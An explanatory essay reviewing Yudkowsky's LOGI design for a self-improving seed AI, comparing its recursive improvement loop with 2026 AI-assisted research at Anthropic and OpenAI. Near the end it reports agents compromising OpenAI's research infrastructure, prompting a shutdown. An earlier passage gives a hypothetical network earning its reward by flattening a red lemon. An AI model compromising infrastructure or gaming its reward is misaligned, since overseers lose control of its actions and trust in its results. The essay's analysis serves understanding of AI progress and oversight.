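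Yudkowsky's most concrete proposal for a codic cortex dates from 2000. It would run each line of code on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to build a statistical picture of what the line does. It might also detect that a line never checks whether a piece of data exists before using it, or that the data always exists. Higher layers might perceive that a program is modular, or even elegant. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program line by line soon loses track, but an AI with a codic cortex would see as much of the program at once as its working memory allowed.

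Testing whole programs in this way would expose the faulty version immediately, but matching the two correct ones would be harder. For n = 30, the iterative program loops 30 times, while the recursive one makes about 2.7 million calls. If one of the random inputs were 100, the recursive program would need about 10^21 calls, which would take more than 36,000 years at a billion calls a second. Most programmers would say that these are different algorithms for the same calculation. An AI that wants to improve its own code has to recognize that both programs give the same results and that one is far too slow for large inputs, so what Yudkowsky called orientation would have to include running time.

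Years later, a reader of LOGI tried to work out the missing design in a post called *Sensory modality for code*. The reader started from a vision system for robot football, which finds patches of colour, groups them into robots and tracks where they go. By analogy, a sense for code might replace each group of instructions with a box labelled with what the instructions do, then group the boxes. The reader got stuck on how to produce the labels.

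In the *Sensory modality for code* comments, one critic doubted that such a sense could exist, because a single wrong bit can ruin a program, whereas nobody needs to see every atom of a wall to know that it is solid. Another pointed out that no general method can answer many questions about programs, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Yudkowsky had largely anticipated the second objection. Human vision works on the kinds of scenes found in the world and is useless on random dots, and he warned that a sense which handled every possible program equally well was probably extracting the wrong information. The first objection applies to ordinary code too, as the faulty Fibonacci program shows. A sense for code could detect that mistake from the program's behaviour, but not from a summary of its text.

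LOGI gave programmers no list of layers for any of the three senses and no format for the information that passes between them. Yudkowsky called the paper descriptive rather than constructive, and estimated that listing the code-level issues alone would take up at least a third of a full account of how to build a general AI. The controllers for code are especially unclear. A controller for sight turns an imagined edge into part of a picture, so a controller for code would presumably turn an imagined "program that finds prime numbers" into instructions. But that is programming, and Yudkowsky had said in 2000 that a codic cortex does not write programs.

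## How was a LOGI mind to form concepts and think with them?

Programmers were to write the AI's senses, but the AI would form its own concepts. Yudkowsky wrote more about concepts than about any other level, and suspected that most of the machinery behind human thought might be at that level.

### What a concept has to do

A person who knows what "red" means can recognise a red tomato and can also picture a red lemon. Yudkowsky wanted one stored pattern, the concept kernel, to do both jobs, working through both the feature detectors and the feature controllers. The AI would also have to learn the kernel from its own experience with a practical amount of computing. LOGI lists recognising and altering as a single requirement, and adds that a kernel must have enough internal structure to combine with other kernels.

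For "red", recognition and learning are easy to achieve together. A programmer could train an ordinary neural network on thousands of images labelled "red" or "not red" until it could tell them apart. But its classifications would contain no instructions for making a lemon red. The programmer might train a second network to alter images, rewarding it whenever the first classified the result as red. The second network could easily earn the reward by filling the lemon's outline with flat, bright red, which removes the curve and texture of the peel, or by replacing the lemon with a remembered tomato. Either image would probably score higher than a proper red lemon.

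If the programmer wrote a good recolouring routine by hand instead, the AI would not have learned it and could not produce one for its next concept. A solution to one requirement often rules out a solution to another, so Yudkowsky thought the difficulties multiplied rather than added up. He guessed that a kernel should be a pattern stored in a format close to that of the senses, not a pair of trained procedures. LOGI contains an example of such a format for the simplest concepts, but not a general one.

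### The red key

In this example, the AI plays a game in which it must pick the key to a lock from a large set of objects. The hidden rule is that red objects open the lock, and after each attempt the AI finds out only whether it was right. Suppose its visual sense describes colour by three numbers from 0 to 100, and these five keys have worked so far. LOGI gives no figures, so these are illustrative.

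| Correct key | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 86 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 94 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 88 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 92 | 6 | 6 |
| Centre (average) | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The game's objects come in every colour, but the keys' colours cluster tightly. The AI detects this and stores a kernel consisting of the feature's name, the cluster's centre and its spread.

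To test a new object, the AI measures how far its colour is from the centre. An object at (93, 13, 7) differs by 3 on each number, or about one standard deviation, so it is a good red. A burgundy object at (50, 5, 15) is 14 standard deviations away on the first number alone, so it does not count as red. Objects in between are red to varying degrees. This matches human categories better than a strict definition would, because people see some members of a category as more typical than others.

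To imagine a red lemon, the AI loads the centre of the cluster into the feature controller for colour. Suppose one side of the lemon is fully lit and the other gets 60 per cent as much light. If the controller sets every pixel to (90, 10, 10), the lemon looks like a flat patch. If it changes only the colour of the lemon's surface, the lit side comes out at (90, 10, 10) and the shaded side at (54, 6, 6), so the lemon still looks round. Yudkowsky thought people probably manage this because they perceive colour as a property of surfaces and objects. The kernel can be so simple only because the hand-written sense handles the harder task of separating surface colour from lighting.

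Clustering on one feature finds only simple rules. If the right key were red when small but blue when large, neither colour nor size would form a single cluster. Yudkowsky didn't think an AI needed a method that could find every rule. He imagined a game in which the colours of the right keys lie on the surface of a sphere in colour space. A short formula describes them, but he doubted that a person playing the game would ever form that concept. He expected people and AIs to use a repertoire of methods, but he described only clustering in enough detail for a programmer to implement.

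Even simple concepts would help the AI notice more complicated patterns. If the correct keys alternate between red and green, their colours form no single cluster, but an AI that already has the concepts "red" and "green" can notice the alternation.

The AI would have to look for clusters constantly, since otherwise it would find only what it had already decided to look for. When it noticed one, it would interrupt its current train of thought, verify the cluster, create the concept and begin checking new imagery against it. Yudkowsky conjectured that this checking might use more computing power than anything else an AI does. He suggested starting with rough checks that need little computation. Distant computers in the system could also search for hints, because a false alarm does no harm if the AI verifies it before acting.

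### A triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky asked his readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges, but thought others might see a tetrahedron, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He cautioned that the exercise was meant to introduce ideas he would argue for later, not to serve as evidence for his theory. He needed to say so because the image forms in less than a second and he had to guess at most of the steps that produce it.

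In Yudkowsky's reconstruction of how he imagined a triangular light bulb, "triangular" first supplies a shape, rather than the colour or line thickness of whatever triangle comes to mind. He supposed that past use of the word had marked shape as what matters. A flat triangle conflicts with a three-dimensional light bulb, and his mind might have resolved this by trying several concepts related to "triangle" at once and keeping the best fit, "pyramid". The glass pyramid had sharp edges, which people learn early to treat as dangerous. He noticed this second conflict, and the edges became smooth.

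Yudkowsky proposed that the mind resolves such conflicts layer by layer, a process he called "holonic conflict resolution". When the mind imagines an object, it starts with the controllers for high-level features, such as overall shape. These direct the controllers for lower-level features, such as surfaces and edges, and so on down to the equivalent of pixels. If instructions conflict at some layer, that layer either resolves the conflict or passes it to the layer above. The mind could therefore replace the triangle with a pyramid before working out any edges, and it would stop at the first image that was good enough.

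He contrasted this with methods that repeatedly adjust a whole image in search of the best arrangement. The brain forms an image in under a second, so at 200 steps a second it has time for fewer than 200 steps in a row, too few for a long search of that kind. Computers don't have this limit, so the argument applies better to people than to AI design.

LOGI specifies which way information flows, but not how a layer detects a conflict or finds a solution. Yudkowsky presented the process as a framework that still needed those methods. He thought the most interesting part of the example was how he came to think of smoothing the edges, since choosing that option was easy once he had it, but he could not explain how he had thought of it.

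While editing a draft of LOGI, Yudkowsky discovered that a psychologist had already published one of the main ideas behind it. In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) argued that people think with the same brain systems they use to perceive. Attention picks out one part of an experience, such as the colour green or the sound of purring, and the brain stores it. Memories of the same part gradually form a "simulator", which can recognise new examples and re-create the part in endless variations. Simulators can also combine to produce images of things the person has never seen.

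Barsalou argued against theories in which the mind translates perceptions into arbitrary symbols. He pointed out that nobody had explained how the translation works in either direction. He also cited evidence that damage to the visual system disrupts people's knowledge of categories they know mainly by sight, such as birds. This is good evidence that human concepts depend on the senses. But somebody programming a concept kernel has to specify the format in which a simulator is stored, which a psychologist can leave open.

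### Learning "five"

Attention can pick out the green in an experience because the green is already there. On the classical view, all abstraction works this way, so that a person forms the concept "red" by ignoring shape, size and everything else except colour. Yudkowsky thought this could explain only a limited range of concepts. His counterexample was an AI that has to discover what these strings have in common:

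```
hcfrb   yhumd   exbvb   gxqrc
```

and what distinguishes them from these:

```
ndaxfw   qiqa   r   rvm   zinw
```

Each string in the upper group has five letters. If the AI's senses don't count letters, nothing in its imagery represents that number, so it can't reach the concept of "five" by ignoring other details and has to construct it. People also have to construct concepts of larger numbers such as nine, because we perceive exact quantities directly only when they are small.

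The strings come from Copycat, a program that solves analogy problems. If "abc" changes to "abd", for example, what should "ssrrqqpp" change to? *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1988) describes a run in which Copycat answered "ssrrqqoo". Small pieces of code, which the program chose partly at random, looked for relations within and between the strings. They grouped the repeated letters, matched the "c" with the group "pp", and found that the groups run backwards through the alphabet. The program then translated its initial rule, "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", into "replace the rightmost group by its predecessor". Without the translation, the answer would have been "ssrrqqpq".

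Hofstadter and Mitchell called such a substitution a "conceptual slippage". Copycat keeps its concepts in a network, and a concept slips more easily to one nearby. The distances change during a run, so that if one concept slips to its opposite, other pairs of opposites also move closer together. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) also describes a "temperature" that measures how well the program's current interpretation holds together. The program acts more randomly when the temperature is high, which means the interpretation holds together badly.

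Yudkowsky thought Copycat was the best existing program for perceiving analogies, and the step from "triangle" to "pyramid" was the kind of slippage it performed. But its programmers had built its network of concepts by hand, including a way to count letters, and it could not learn new ones. It could therefore show how a mind might use concepts flexibly, but not how an AI would acquire them. Yudkowsky did not fault the programmers for this, because they had not set out to study learning.

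Yudkowsky used matching, one of Copycat's basic operations, to construct the concept "five". The AI recalls an example of the concept, say "yhumd", and pairs its letters one to one with those of the string it is testing. The string counts as five only if no letter in either is left over. The string "hcfrb" passes, with the pairs h–y, c–h, f–u, r–m and b–d. The string "zinw" fails because the "d" of the example is left over, and "ndaxfw" fails because its own "w" is left over.

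Copycat did not require a complete match. Hofstadter and Mitchell showed it solving a problem with "pqrs" while leaving the "b" of "abc" unmatched, which they considered proper because an analogy need not cover every detail. Yudkowsky cited a later account in which Copycat favours complete matches, but the AI would still have to learn that a complete match is useful for an analogy and essential for a number.

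#### The lessons

The AI would have to learn the parts of this procedure before it could learn "five". It would start with the fact that objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere, which programmers could build into its senses. By putting pegs in holes, it would discover that one peg cannot fill two holes and that two pegs cannot share a hole. It would also learn to notice a peg or hole with no partner. Together these would give it one-to-one matching, which would let it tell that two groups are the same size without counting either.

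Next, the AI would face a task in which every right answer has five members. It could notice that the right answers all match one remembered example, and then store that example together with the matching test. Yudkowsky's correspondent Carl Feynman pointed out that if one group matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third, so matching sorts all groups into classes, one for each natural number. Yudkowsky did not explain how an AI would form the general concept "number", because he lacked the space.

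A programmer could write a routine that counts letters in a few minutes, but Yudkowsky thought the slower route would produce a better concept. A routine that counts billiard balls wouldn't count groups of balls, sounds or the AI's own thoughts unless somebody had thought to extend it. The AI could also take the matching procedure apart and change it:

| Change to the matching procedure | New concept |
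|---|---|
| Allow leftovers in the group under test | Five or more |
| Allow leftovers in the remembered example | Five or fewer |
| Require a leftover in the group under test | More than five |
| Compare two new groups and use no example | The same number as |

The 2002 text mistakenly swaps the first two results, but this doesn't affect its argument that small changes to this concept produce other useful concepts, whereas a small change to a hand-written counting routine would usually break it.

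Yudkowsky wanted to teach each step through a "microtask", a problem that the AI could solve only by forming the right concept. In the simplest version, the AI must choose the right option at ten gates in a row. By guessing, it would succeed once in 1,024 attempts with two options per gate, and about once in a million with four, as in his billiards example. In a harder task, the AI would divide nine pegs among three rooms with four, three and two holes, and would see whether every peg fitted only after it had divided them all.

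He realised that an AI might pass for the wrong reason. If the AI took four milliseconds to look at each ball, it could learn to choose whatever took about 20 milliseconds to look at. An experiment that had seemed to show that infants notice numbers had a similar flaw, because the infants turned out to be responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes another case, a set of visual puzzles with eight possible answers each. The puzzles' designers had made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, so the right answer was the one that shared most with the rest. A neural network given only the answers therefore scored about 90 per cent.

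The microtasks also create a problem, because an AI needs to understand what a button is before it can press the right one. Yudkowsky's temporary handmade concepts would have to supply that understanding. A more serious gap is that he listed what the AI should learn, and in what order, but gave no algorithm for assembling those pieces into a procedure. The AI only had to calculate an average and a spread for the red key, but it had to invent something quite like a short program for "five".

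### From concepts to thoughts

A thought uses concepts to build or change a particular mental image. In the sentence "the small red ball is behind the green one", each word is a tag that calls up a concept, and grammar determines what each concept should act on. The AI would picture two balls, make one small and red and the other green, and put the red one behind the green one. Its visual sense would then hide part of the red ball, although the sentence doesn't mention this. Yudkowsky considered such consequences a major reason to think with images.

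People can reason about "an object that costs $1,000" without knowing what it looks like. If they learn that it is red, they can remember this and apply it once they have a mental image of the object. Even before then, someone who believed that all penguins are green could conclude that the object is not a penguin. Yudkowsky guessed that other animals find language so hard because they cannot hold a concept in mind before they have an image to apply it to. But he warned programmers not to build an AI that reasons only abstractly, because even the conclusion about the penguin relies on red and green excluding each other, which people know from seeing colours.

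The AI could think without putting its thoughts into words. Yudkowsky suspected that people have an inner voice because thought and language evolved together, and that an AI could use structures of concepts directly. Conversation with humans could come much later. The programmers would still need a way to translate the AI's thoughts if they wanted to observe them.

#### Where thoughts come from

A mind has many possible next thoughts, and Yudkowsky divided the selection among them into two parts. Some processes, which he called sequiturs, suggest thoughts, and others check whether a suggestion is interesting enough to become one. For example, a sequitur might detect that something in the current image fits a stored concept. The suggestion is more likely to become a thought if that concept is rare, has been useful before, or bears on a question the mind is already considering.

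For Yudkowsky, an AI that believed all red billiard balls are gigantic would have to do more than store that sentence. It would have to picture a gigantic ball whenever it imagined a red one, and be surprised if it saw a small one. The surprise would then shift its attention to a question, such as why this ball is small. He called a question a "thought magnet", because it makes relevant thoughts more likely to surface, and a goal an "action magnet".

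The AI would also keep track of what each belief relies on. Suppose it is 50 per cent confident that an object is blue and 50 per cent confident that blue objects are large. If these beliefs are independent, multiplying them gives a 25 per cent chance that the object is blue and therefore large. But if both follow from a third belief that is 50 per cent certain, they are true or false together, and the chance is 50 per cent. An AI that stored only the two percentages could not tell these cases apart.

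LOGI names several kinds of sequitur and several considerations for checking sequiturs, but gives no formula for weighing those considerations against each other. Yudkowsky thought it was acceptable for an early AI to miss many obvious thoughts, as long as the ones it had were enough for it to reason about any subject. He gave no way to estimate how many thoughts would be enough.

#### Deliberation

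Yudkowsky described the main activities of deliberation as ways of filling gaps in a model of causes and effects. An explanation fills a gap about the past, a prediction fills one about the future, and a plan fills one about the AI's own future actions. In the billiards example, the AI might explain the small red ball by finding that someone had repainted it. It could then predict that another repainted ball would also be small, and plan to check red balls for traces of old paint before assuming they are gigantic.

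Designing something means working down from a general purpose to parts the designer can specify directly. The design of a bicycle starts with the goal of good transport, which requires fast propulsion, which requires something that pushes on the ground. This leads to a wheel, and then to spokes and tyres.

Yudkowsky thought programmers should not write these activities as fixed routines. In older AI systems based on strict logic, a single contradiction could make all the conclusions worthless. In a LOGI mind, a contradiction would be one more thing to think about. He applied this to the television cliché in which somebody destroys a robot by telling it "This sentence is false". The AI would start going in circles, because if the sentence is true it must be false, and vice versa. But it might notice that it was repeating itself, think about the repetition and prove that the loop would never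 end. He added that "we won't know whether it really works this way until we try it".

### Four tests of a model

A programmer can easily claim that something in a computer, such as the token CANARY, corresponds to the world. Yudkowsky therefore described four increasingly demanding tests of an AI's model, called sensory, predictive, decisive and manipulative "bindings". A ball rolling along a straight, frictionless track can illustrate all four, again with made-up numbers.

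| Test | What the AI must do | The rolling ball |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Have a model that matches the world | The model has the ball at 2 metres, moving at 0.5 metres a second, and so it is |
| Predictive | Predict what will happen | The AI predicts that the ball will be at 4 metres after 4 seconds |
| Decisive | Choose the best of a few given actions | The AI wants the ball at 6 metres after 4 seconds and can set its speed to 0.5, 1 or 1.5. It predicts 4, 6 and 8 metres, and chooses 1 |
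| Manipulative | Invent actions that achieve a goal | The AI wants the ball at 7.3 metres and can choose any speed. It works backwards: (7.3 − 2) ÷ 4 = 1.325 |

If another ball blocked the track, the AI would have to think of moving that ball first, although nobody had listed this as an option. This is manipulation in the full sense because the AI has to come up with a sequence of actions, not just a number.

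Each test is harder to pass by accident than the last. Anyone can claim a sensory match, but an AI whose model put the ball in the wrong place would keep missing its target. Yudkowsky held that beliefs are useful because they are true, so usefulness is good evidence of truth, but he did not conclude that "true" just means "useful".

Yudkowsky thought that an AI could try out every action on a short list, but would need something like backward reasoning when it could choose any value in a continuous range. This distinction between deciding and manipulating is too sharp. If an AI predicted 6 metres for a speed of 1 and 8 metres for a speed of 1.5, it could try 1.25, then 1.375, and soon get as close as it needed to a target of 7.3 metres without working backwards. Yudkowsky allowed for such trial and adjustment in more complicated problems. The method fails when there are too many choices to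 adjust one at a time, as in designing a bicycle.

### Goals

Goals were the one place where Yudkowsky argued for a definition that traditional AI already used. Some outcomes have intrinsic value to the AI, and he called the description of these its supergoal. Everything else is desirable only as far as the AI predicts that it will lead to them. The desirability D of an event e is

D(e) = u(e) + Σ P(f | e) × u(f)

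where u is intrinsic value, f stands for each possible later event, and P(f | e) is the probability that f will happen as a consequence of e.

Suppose the AI values only passing a gate, with a value of 10. If touching the right button leads to passing nine times out of ten, touching it has a desirability of 9. If moving towards the button leads to touching it eight times out of ten, moving towards it has a desirability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 10, or 7.2. Touching the button is now a subgoal, and the AI can look for ways to do that without rethinking the whole chain each time.

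This shortcut assumes that the way the AI reaches the button doesn't affect what happens next. If it approached so fast that it knocked the button out of place, it would touch the button but not pass the gate, so the approach should not inherit any desirability. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to notice such exceptions and narrow its description of the subgoal, in this case to touching the button gently. It would also have to watch for side effects that harm other goals.

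Planning differs from prediction in two further ways. First, the AI has to consider what difference an action would make. If it predicts that a gate will open whether or not it presses a button, it has no reason to press the button, however confident it is that the gate will open. Second, the AI has to know what causes what. A cock's crow is useful for predicting that the sun will soon rise, but it doesn't cause the sunrise, so a plan to bring on the dawn by making a cock crow would fail.

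The formula specifies how value passes from ends to means, but the AI would still have to get its probabilities from its own beliefs, and somebody would have to choose the supergoal. Yudkowsky said little about that choice in LOGI because he had treated it at length in "Creating Friendly AI", but he advised against copying human motivation. He argued that evolution gave humans many separate drives without connecting them to the purpose they served. The sex drive exists because it led to reproduction, yet people who use contraception still have it. In a LOGI mind, a subgoal would lose its value as soon as the AI saw that it no longer served the supergoal.

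### When the AI could say "I"

Yudkowsky also applied his tests to an AI's model of itself, using an imaginary AI called Aisa. If programmers only gave Aisa a token for its own name, the token would mean no more to it than CANARY. But if Aisa noticed when it used a particular rule of thumb, predicted when it would use the rule again, and learned to give the rule more computing power where it works well, it would have a model of itself that passes all four tests.

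That still might not justify the word "I", because Aisa could build an equally good model of another AI. Yudkowsky thought the difference was in planning. If a plan has three steps and only the last achieves anything, the first is worth taking only if Aisa expects to carry out the other two. Aisa can decide to carry them out, whereas it could only predict what another AI would do. He thought this was enough for an AI to use "I" legitimately, but said it was not a test of consciousness or moral standing.

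## How was the AI supposed to improve itself?

An AI that gave more computing power to its more useful rules of thumb, as Aisa did, would already be improving itself a little. The last part of LOGI deals with a larger step, in which the AI rewrites the code it runs on. Yudkowsky assumed here that programmers had already built a working general intelligence, and he admitted that this might look like hubris. He called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", because an AI with no intelligence would have nothing to improve itself with.

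### What evolution could not redesign

Yudkowsky thought evolution had missed large improvements to the mind. Evolution finds thousands of small improvements, but it cannot plan ahead, so it can rarely make two changes that are useful only together.

His example was the genetic code. Cells read DNA in groups of three bases, called codons. The 64 codons stand for only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, plus a stop signal, so many codons are duplicates. Reassigning a duplicate to a twenty-first amino acid would make new proteins possible. But that codon already occurs throughout the genome, so the change would put the wrong amino acid into a huge number of existing proteins. A designer would first replace the codon everywhere with one of its duplicates. Evolution can't coordinate so many changes, so the inefficient code survives.

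He expected the brain to have the same kind of flaw. Nearly all of it evolved before deliberate thought, and the older parts have had little time to adapt to it. People can think about their own thoughts, for instance, but they can't inspect how they store a concept or how their attention moves.

### What a designed mind might do better

Yudkowsky began with the human advantages: the brain had, by his estimate, far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of 2002, its circuits were naturally good at recognising patterns, and its design was known to work. Computer programs, on the other hand, don't get bored or lose track of a long calculation. He warned that a real AI might not inherit these strengths, since it would resemble an ordinary program no more than a human resembles a cell.

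The proposed sense for program code was the most useful advantage for self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought an AI with this sense might program better than people while still less intelligent than they are in most other ways. It could also examine parts of itself that have no visible counterpart in human thought, such as a concept kernel or the process that selects the next thought, and apply its full intelligence to them. It might write a new routine and build it into its own thinking, as if Kasparov could attach a search program to his intuition about a chessboard.

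Hardware offered further gains. In the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, the front of the brain grew about sixfold relative to what would be expected in a primate. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years, and a project with impressive results could raise money and buy more immediately. Yudkowsky conceded that intelligence is more software than hardware, so the comparison is little guide to how much cleverer the extra computing power would make an AI. He also expected AIs to share memories and skills directly. He doubted that anyone would bother to divide a computer among several AIs, since one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees, even though six humans have an advantage over one.

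Most of this is plausible for the mind LOGI describes, in which programmers have written the lower levels and know what each part does. It is less plausible for a mind that learns most of its structure, because such an AI could have complete access to its own memory and find only a large collection of unexplained numbers.

### From the programmers' work to the AI's

LOGI divides the work of improving the AI into four stages, according to how much of it the AI does. Yudkowsky then names two more stages as the obvious continuation. He left them off his list because AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo.

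| Stage | What the AI contributes | Who drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It makes code run faster without changing the design, like an ordinary compiler | The programmers |
| 2 | It understands and improves a handful of its own parts | The programmers, whose work it doesn't noticeably speed up |
| 3 | It does a significant share of the work | The programmers, who supply nearly all the creativity |
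| 4 | It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers | The programmers, who are better at it or have more time |
| 5 | It contributes about as much as the programmers | Both |
| 6 | It contributes more than the programmers | The AI |

The AI would begin by improving small parts of itself for which the programmers could supply a simple measure of success. How far it got would depend on how well it understood code. For example, a stack stores items so that the last one in is the first one out. A programmer can build one as a row of numbered slots or as a chain in which each item points to the next. A compiler can speed up either version, but it doesn't identify both as stacks. An AI with the next level of understanding would recognise this and could swap one for the other. Later it would be able to trace a measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly the right concept comes to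 mind, to the algorithm responsible, and try out new algorithms. Eventually it would understand how the parts combine to produce intelligence, and could invent a part that nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky added at each point that an AI able to invent something would not necessarily invent anything better than the programmers' version.

The feedback starts as soon as the AI has improved one component. Suppose it speeds up the routine that searches its memory. The programmers then improve the way it forms concepts, which makes it slightly more intelligent, so it returns to the memory routine and finds an improvement it missed the first time. Such secondary gains are small when the AI is responsible for only a few small components, and Yudkowsky expected human work to dominate the early years completely.

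Yudkowsky gave no date or level of ability at which the AI would overtake its programmers, but he thought it could do so before it matched them in general intelligence. Compilers had already overtaken people at writing machine code. A skilled person might still beat a compiler on a short, critical piece, but hardly anyone tried to on a whole program, because the work is tedious and compilers are fast. An AI with a sense for code might design programs just as quickly and tirelessly. And if people managed to raise an AI to their own level, Yudkowsky thought it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that it could never do the programming they had just done. That seems right, but it gets the AI only to the fifth stage, and only if the programmers can take it most of the way there.

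### Why would it keep going?

Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed in 50,000 years. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. Strong self-improvement, which he thought had no precedent in nature, is the recursive self-improvement of a seed AI, which also gets better at making improvements. He thought progress might be slower than exponential while the AI was stupid, and faster than exponential later.

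The AI's self-improvement depends on whether each improvement makes it intelligent enough to find the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to climbing a ladder, where each rung has to bring enough new improvements into view to reach the rung above, and to a row of dominoes, where the arrangement is what matters. Suppose the programmers make an improvement worth 10 points on some scale of ability, which enables the AI to make a second improvement, which enables a third, and so on.

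| Size of each gain compared with the one before | The first four gains | Total if the process never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 |
| Nine tenths | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 100 |
| The same | 10, 10, 10, 10 | No limit |
| A tenth larger | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 | No limit, and each gain is bigger |

Open-ended self-improvement needs gains that don't keep shrinking like those in the first two rows. The argument depends on this premise more than on any other, but LOGI gives no estimate of the ratio. The first few rounds wouldn't settle the question either, since gains of 10, 9 and 8.1 look quite promising, but if they keep shrinking at that rate, their total never exceeds 100.

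One reason to expect the gains to shrink is that an AI will tend to find the easy improvements first, as programmers do, so the rest will take more intelligence to find. The process can continue at the same pace only if the AI's intelligence grows as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement.

Yudkowsky accepted that self-improvement brings diminishing returns in simple programs. A compiler soon runs out of improvements. A program that searches for them can find more, but each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the last. This was a considerable change of mind, since in April 1999 he had imagined a self-optimising compiler leading to the Singularity. He argued that an AI that became genuinely smarter or more creative would start to see new kinds of improvement instead of searching for the last few of the old kind. This may be true, but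 it restates the disputed premise, and he had no example of a program that had done it.

Yudkowsky had better arguments against the idea that progress would stop at the human level. Humans were the first species intelligent enough to study their own evolution, and nothing suggests that the first species to manage this is also the most intelligent one possible. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the limits for neurons and transistors both fell exactly at the human level. He concluded that an AI might remain below that level for a long time, or go far above it, but would not stay equal to us for long. This is a persuasive case that the limit isn't at the human level, but it doesn't show that an AI would get past us by its own efforts. An AI could also do so through decades of human work and steadily better hardware, with little feedback.

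Yudkowsky's last argument was that evolution had produced general intelligence without being intelligent, so the steps could not require much intelligence. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and it would have continued at much the same rate however intelligent its latest products were. Its success is evidence that the improvements exist, but not that finding one makes the next easier to find. Yudkowsky admitted that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins or how fast it would go afterwards, although the institute had published a forecast the year before.

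### AI research in 2026

AI now speeds up the development of AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of model capabilities were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

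METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. On these figures, AI supplies roughly two fifths of current progress.

The uncertainty is large. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

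Progress can also speed up without feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress since 2023 and found a speed-up in three. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. One new method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured. Reasoning models probably don't fully explain the faster pace at Anthropic, because they first appeared in late 2024 and METR's comparison period already includes a year of them.

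Researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, work with agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, although before June agents had done fewer hours than people. The agents wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems, to the point that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. Very little of their output was high-level planning. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once.

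A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents in the report completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Results varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

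On LOGI's scale this is the third stage. AI does a significant share of the work, but people still choose the goals and judge the results. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Some researchers saw signs that this might change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

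### How close is this to LOGI's loop?

Current AI development resembles LOGI in substance, because a model helps to build its successor, which is then better at helping to build the one after that. The improver changes from one round to the next, so by Yudkowsky's definition this is strong self-improvement, though people still do much of the improving. He was also right that AI would be useful early on for work that needs patience and has a clear measure of success, such as watching a training run.

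The mechanism is different, though, because LOGI's AI would rewrite its memory routine and then think with the new one, while an agent at OpenAI edits the code that researchers use to train and test models. The agent's own abilities stay as they were, but a good change benefits a later model. That model's abilities will consist mostly of numbers adjusted during training. It will have no readable routine for memory or for forming concepts that an agent could open and improve, so a sense for code would not help much.

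Each round therefore needs experiments and a training run, which take a lot of computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear, and its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks AI does worst. This is another form of the objection about shrinking gains. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that AI may already have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, but others at METR disagree. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year or two of measurements can't show whether the gains will eventually shrink.

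Companies can also interrupt the loop, at least in part. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In August it put new restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power researchers used for training experiments with them fell by 59 per cent in a week. But the researchers made up for about 85 per cent of the fall by moving computing power to other models.

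## Why did Yudkowsky abandon the work, and what exactly did he take back?

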